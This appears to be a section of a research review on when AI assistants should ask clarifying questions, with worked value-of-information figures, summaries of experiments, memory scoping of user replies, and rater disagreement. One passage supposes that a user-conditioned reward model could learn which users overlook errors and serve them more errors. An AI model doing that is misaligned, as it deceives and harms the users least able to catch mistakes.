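The assistant picks the question with the highest net value and asks it only if that value is above zero. With an illustrative penalty of 0.15 for asking and two possible answers, it asks when its best guess is less than 85% likely to be right.

When the teacher opens a new chat, her history suggests a 90% chance that a physics question is for her pupils. A clarifying question could add at most 0.10, so the assistant gives the plain explanation. If she has just mentioned a university seminar, the probability that she is asking for herself is 69%, by the earlier calculation. A clarifying question could now add 0.31, so the assistant asks. If she wanted the same answer for both purposes, the assistant would not need to ask, however uncertain it was about who would read the answer.

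Asking helps most when it is selective. Suppose the user model is right 95% of the time on half of the requests and 55% of the time on the other half. Always following the model scores 0.75 on average, always asking scores 0.85, and asking only about the uncertain half scores 0.90.

Selective asking loses its benefit if the model is overconfident. If the model is right about only 70% of the requests it rates at 95%, selective asking yields 0.775, which is worse than asking every time. A developer should therefore compare the model's stated probabilities with what users later say they meant.

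### Tests of when to ask and when to commit

One of the tests by Dong and colleagues comes close to a combined design. The assistant sees five of a user's past flight choices and has to predict which of three new flights the user will prefer. The past choices supply a prior, and the assistant can ask about features such as price, stops and airline to reduce the remaining uncertainty before it predicts. Across this task, online shopping and guessing games, the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

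The rule shows a weakness in one game, where Gemini 2.5 Flash had to guess animals, worth 1 point each, and diagnose diseases, worth 10 each. The table compares the rule with the best alternative at each penalty per question.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
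| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The alternatives had an advantage because their settings were chosen after the results were known. When the penalty for asking was highest, though, the best alternative was to ask nothing. A rule with accurate probabilities would have done the same, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. They also gave the assistant a fixed list of questions, so the experiment mainly tests when to ask rather than what to ask.

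Information about other users can improve the prior too. In a second test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had an assistant plan cooking tasks for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. For people it had not encountered before, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of preferences without examples and 56.0% with other people's preferences in its prompt. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

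This supports combining user models with clarifying questions, but the simulated users may resemble one another more than real users do. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose answer is useful only after a second question has been answered.

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained the decision to ask or answer separately from the wording. In their shopping game, a user might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. A right answer adds 1 to the score, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and each clarifying question subtracts 0.1. One language model writes a possible question and a possible answer, and a small trained component called BACE chooses between them.

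Without training, the language model asked questions on 51.9% of the clear requests and failed to ask on 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It earned 0.486 on average, less than the 0.584 earned by never asking. BACE earned 0.940, and a model that imitated ideal decisions earned 0.938. The decision was easy in this game because the assistant received a list of possible items, and the list for a clear request had only one item. BACE followed the rule of asking while more than one item remained in more than 99% of its decisions. The scripted user also always replied accurately.

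An assistant can learn to ask good questions and still stop too soon. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from image descriptions and rewarded an assistant for recovering them through questions. With one question allowed per missing detail and a patient simulated user, recovery rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained assistant recovered only 13.6%, so it had not simply become better at guessing.

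When the assistant could decide when to stop, it usually asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details. This may be because it never had that choice in training. Training with simulated users who ran out of patience did not help. With impatient users and one question allowed per detail, the assistant trained this way recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with patient users.

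M R and colleagues also tested the assistant with 76 people, who each tried to reproduce six images and could stop answering whenever they liked. They report that training produced closer matches with fewer questions and less total time. Every participant had a picture to aim for, so the study provides little evidence about users who are still working out what they want.

In a long task, the value of a question may also depend on when it is asked. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that several decision theories predict this but provide no measurements of it for AI agents. A question about a report's audience is worth less once the report is half written, but a question about its layout may be easier to answer when there is a draft to look at.

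### Learning about a new user

A combined design needs some information about a new user before its prior is very useful. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes and then predict their judgements. The 388 participants said which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions, or made up examples for people to judge. Other participants instead labelled existing examples or wrote a description of their preferences.

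The interviews led to better predictions than the written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better in every comparison, though the difference was not statistically clear for the moral questions. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description.

Interviews can help because people don't always know their own rules. One study participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking about a ".edu" address during the interview could have revealed the exception. The study had only 20 to 30 people per method in each subject, too few to show which type of question is best. It also didn't cover preferences about the style of an assistant's answers.

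For style, a few well-chosen comparisons may work better than a description. PReF, the low-rank method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, picks the pair of answers for which a new user's preference is most uncertain. Ines's three comparisons were all between a brief answer and a deeper one, so they didn't show whether she likes formal prose. A pair that differed mainly in formality would be more useful next.

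To find such a pair, PReF keeps a matrix that records how much past comparisons have revealed about each combination of features:

H = Σ_s w_s × d_s d_sᵀ + βI

The vector d_s is the difference between the two answers' scores on the shared functions in comparison s. The weight w_s is largest when the model predicted that the user was about equally likely to choose either answer, because a predictable choice reveals little. The term βI represents the starting assumption about the user's weights. PReF looks for a pair of answers whose difference d makes dᵀH⁻¹d as large as possible, so it favours features that earlier comparisons have hardly tested.

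In a test with PRISM requests, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, though most of the preference labels were synthetic. In a separate study, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons and then preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. The study did not test answers personalised for someone else, so some of that advantage may come from changes that most people would like.

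With the illustrative values and a penalty of 0.15 per comparison, fifteen comparisons have a total penalty of 2.25. For someone with a stable taste, the resulting user model scores 0.05 more per request than asking every time, so it takes 45 requests to make up for the comparisons. Forty random comparisons would take 120 requests, so asking a question is better for occasional users.

### How far a stored reply should reach

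After a user answers a clarifying question, the assistant has to decide where else the answer applies. Recording which requests the answer covers can keep the assistant from treating a fact about one request as a general preference.

| Scope | Example | When to reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| This request | "This explanation is for my pupils" | Follow-up questions about the same explanation |
| This kind of task | "Keep my lesson materials plain" | Other lesson materials |
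| This person | "I never want bullet points" | Any task, unless the user says otherwise |

The assistant should start with the narrowest scope that fits the reply. If that scope is too narrow, the user has to answer another question, which carries a penalty of 0.15 points. If it is too broad, the user may get the wrong answer, which carries a penalty of one point. With these penalties, the assistant should reuse a reply without asking again only if it is at least 85% likely to lead to the right answer.

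Repeated replies can justify applying a preference more widely, but only if they come from different situations. If the teacher asks for plain language in three lesson plans, the preference applies to lesson materials. If she also asks for it in a letter and in notes for her own course, she may prefer it in general. The assistant could ask "Should I do this for other explanations too?", which takes one extra turn, but then it would not have to infer the answer.

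*QUMem* (2026) argues that a memory system has to work out which facts about a user apply to the current task and time. It also warns that storing several facts as one memory makes it hard to retrieve only the relevant part. If the teacher says "It's for my pupils, and please don't use bullet points", the assistant should save two entries, because the audience applies only to this request while the dislike of bullet points may last for years.

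A single instruction about memory is too general to handle these cases. *PersistBench* (2026) includes two opposite instructions. Under the restrictive one, the assistant ignores memories unless it can't answer correctly without them. Under the permissive one, it uses memories to personalise every response. Ruth could have to repeat that she wants short answers under the first, and the assistant could apply the teacher's lesson preferences to the teacher's own studies under the second.

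Each entry should also record the user's words, the request that prompted them and the date. When the assistant relies on an entry, it can state the assumption briefly, for example "I've kept this plain, as for your pupils." The teacher can then correct it, though people in the smart lock experiment often accepted mistakes in answers that followed their stated preferences.

The flight and cooking experiments combined clarifying questions with information about users, but neither tested whether storing a user's answer helped that user in a later conversation. A developer could test this by giving returning users one of three assistants: one that forgets every answer, one that applies every answer everywhere, and one that applies each answer only within its scope. The test would be most informative on requests where the user's purpose had changed since they answered.

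### When neither repair fits

Some disagreements come from rater error and should not influence the choice of repair. If one answer claims that Schrödinger really put a cat in a box, raters who choose it have probably missed the error. Neither clarifying questions nor a personalised reward model would correct their mistake, and a user-conditioned reward model might even learn which users overlook errors and give those users more of them.

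When raters disagree about a pair, the developer should check the facts in both answers, using experts where necessary, and correct the label or discard the pair. If both answers contain errors, neither label is worth keeping. Showing raters the same pair twice can identify careless choices, but a rater who sincerely believes a false claim will choose the answer that contains it both times.

Leaving errors in can also change the choice of repair. Suppose that 100 split pairs include 25 caused by ambiguity, 55 caused by taste and 20 caused by errors. If raters still disagree about those last 20 pairs after the request is restated, the developer will count them as taste and estimate p at 0.25. Without the errors, p is 25/80, or 0.31. With the illustrative values, asking once is better when p is 0.25, and asking every time is better when p is 0.31.

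When raters disagree about refusals, the developer needs a written policy that states which requests the assistant refuses, which facts would change the decision and what help it can still offer. If a user asks how to pick a lock, the policy might allow a general explanation of how locks work but not instructions for opening a particular brand and model of lock. The developer can then ask raters which answer follows the policy, and keep the raters' personal preferences about refusing out of the user model.

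The policy doesn't have to settle every detail. Some users may want a short refusal and others a fuller explanation, and the assistant can adapt to each. But if raters who have read the policy still disagree about whether to refuse, its wording is probably unclear, and the developer should revise it before training on their labels.
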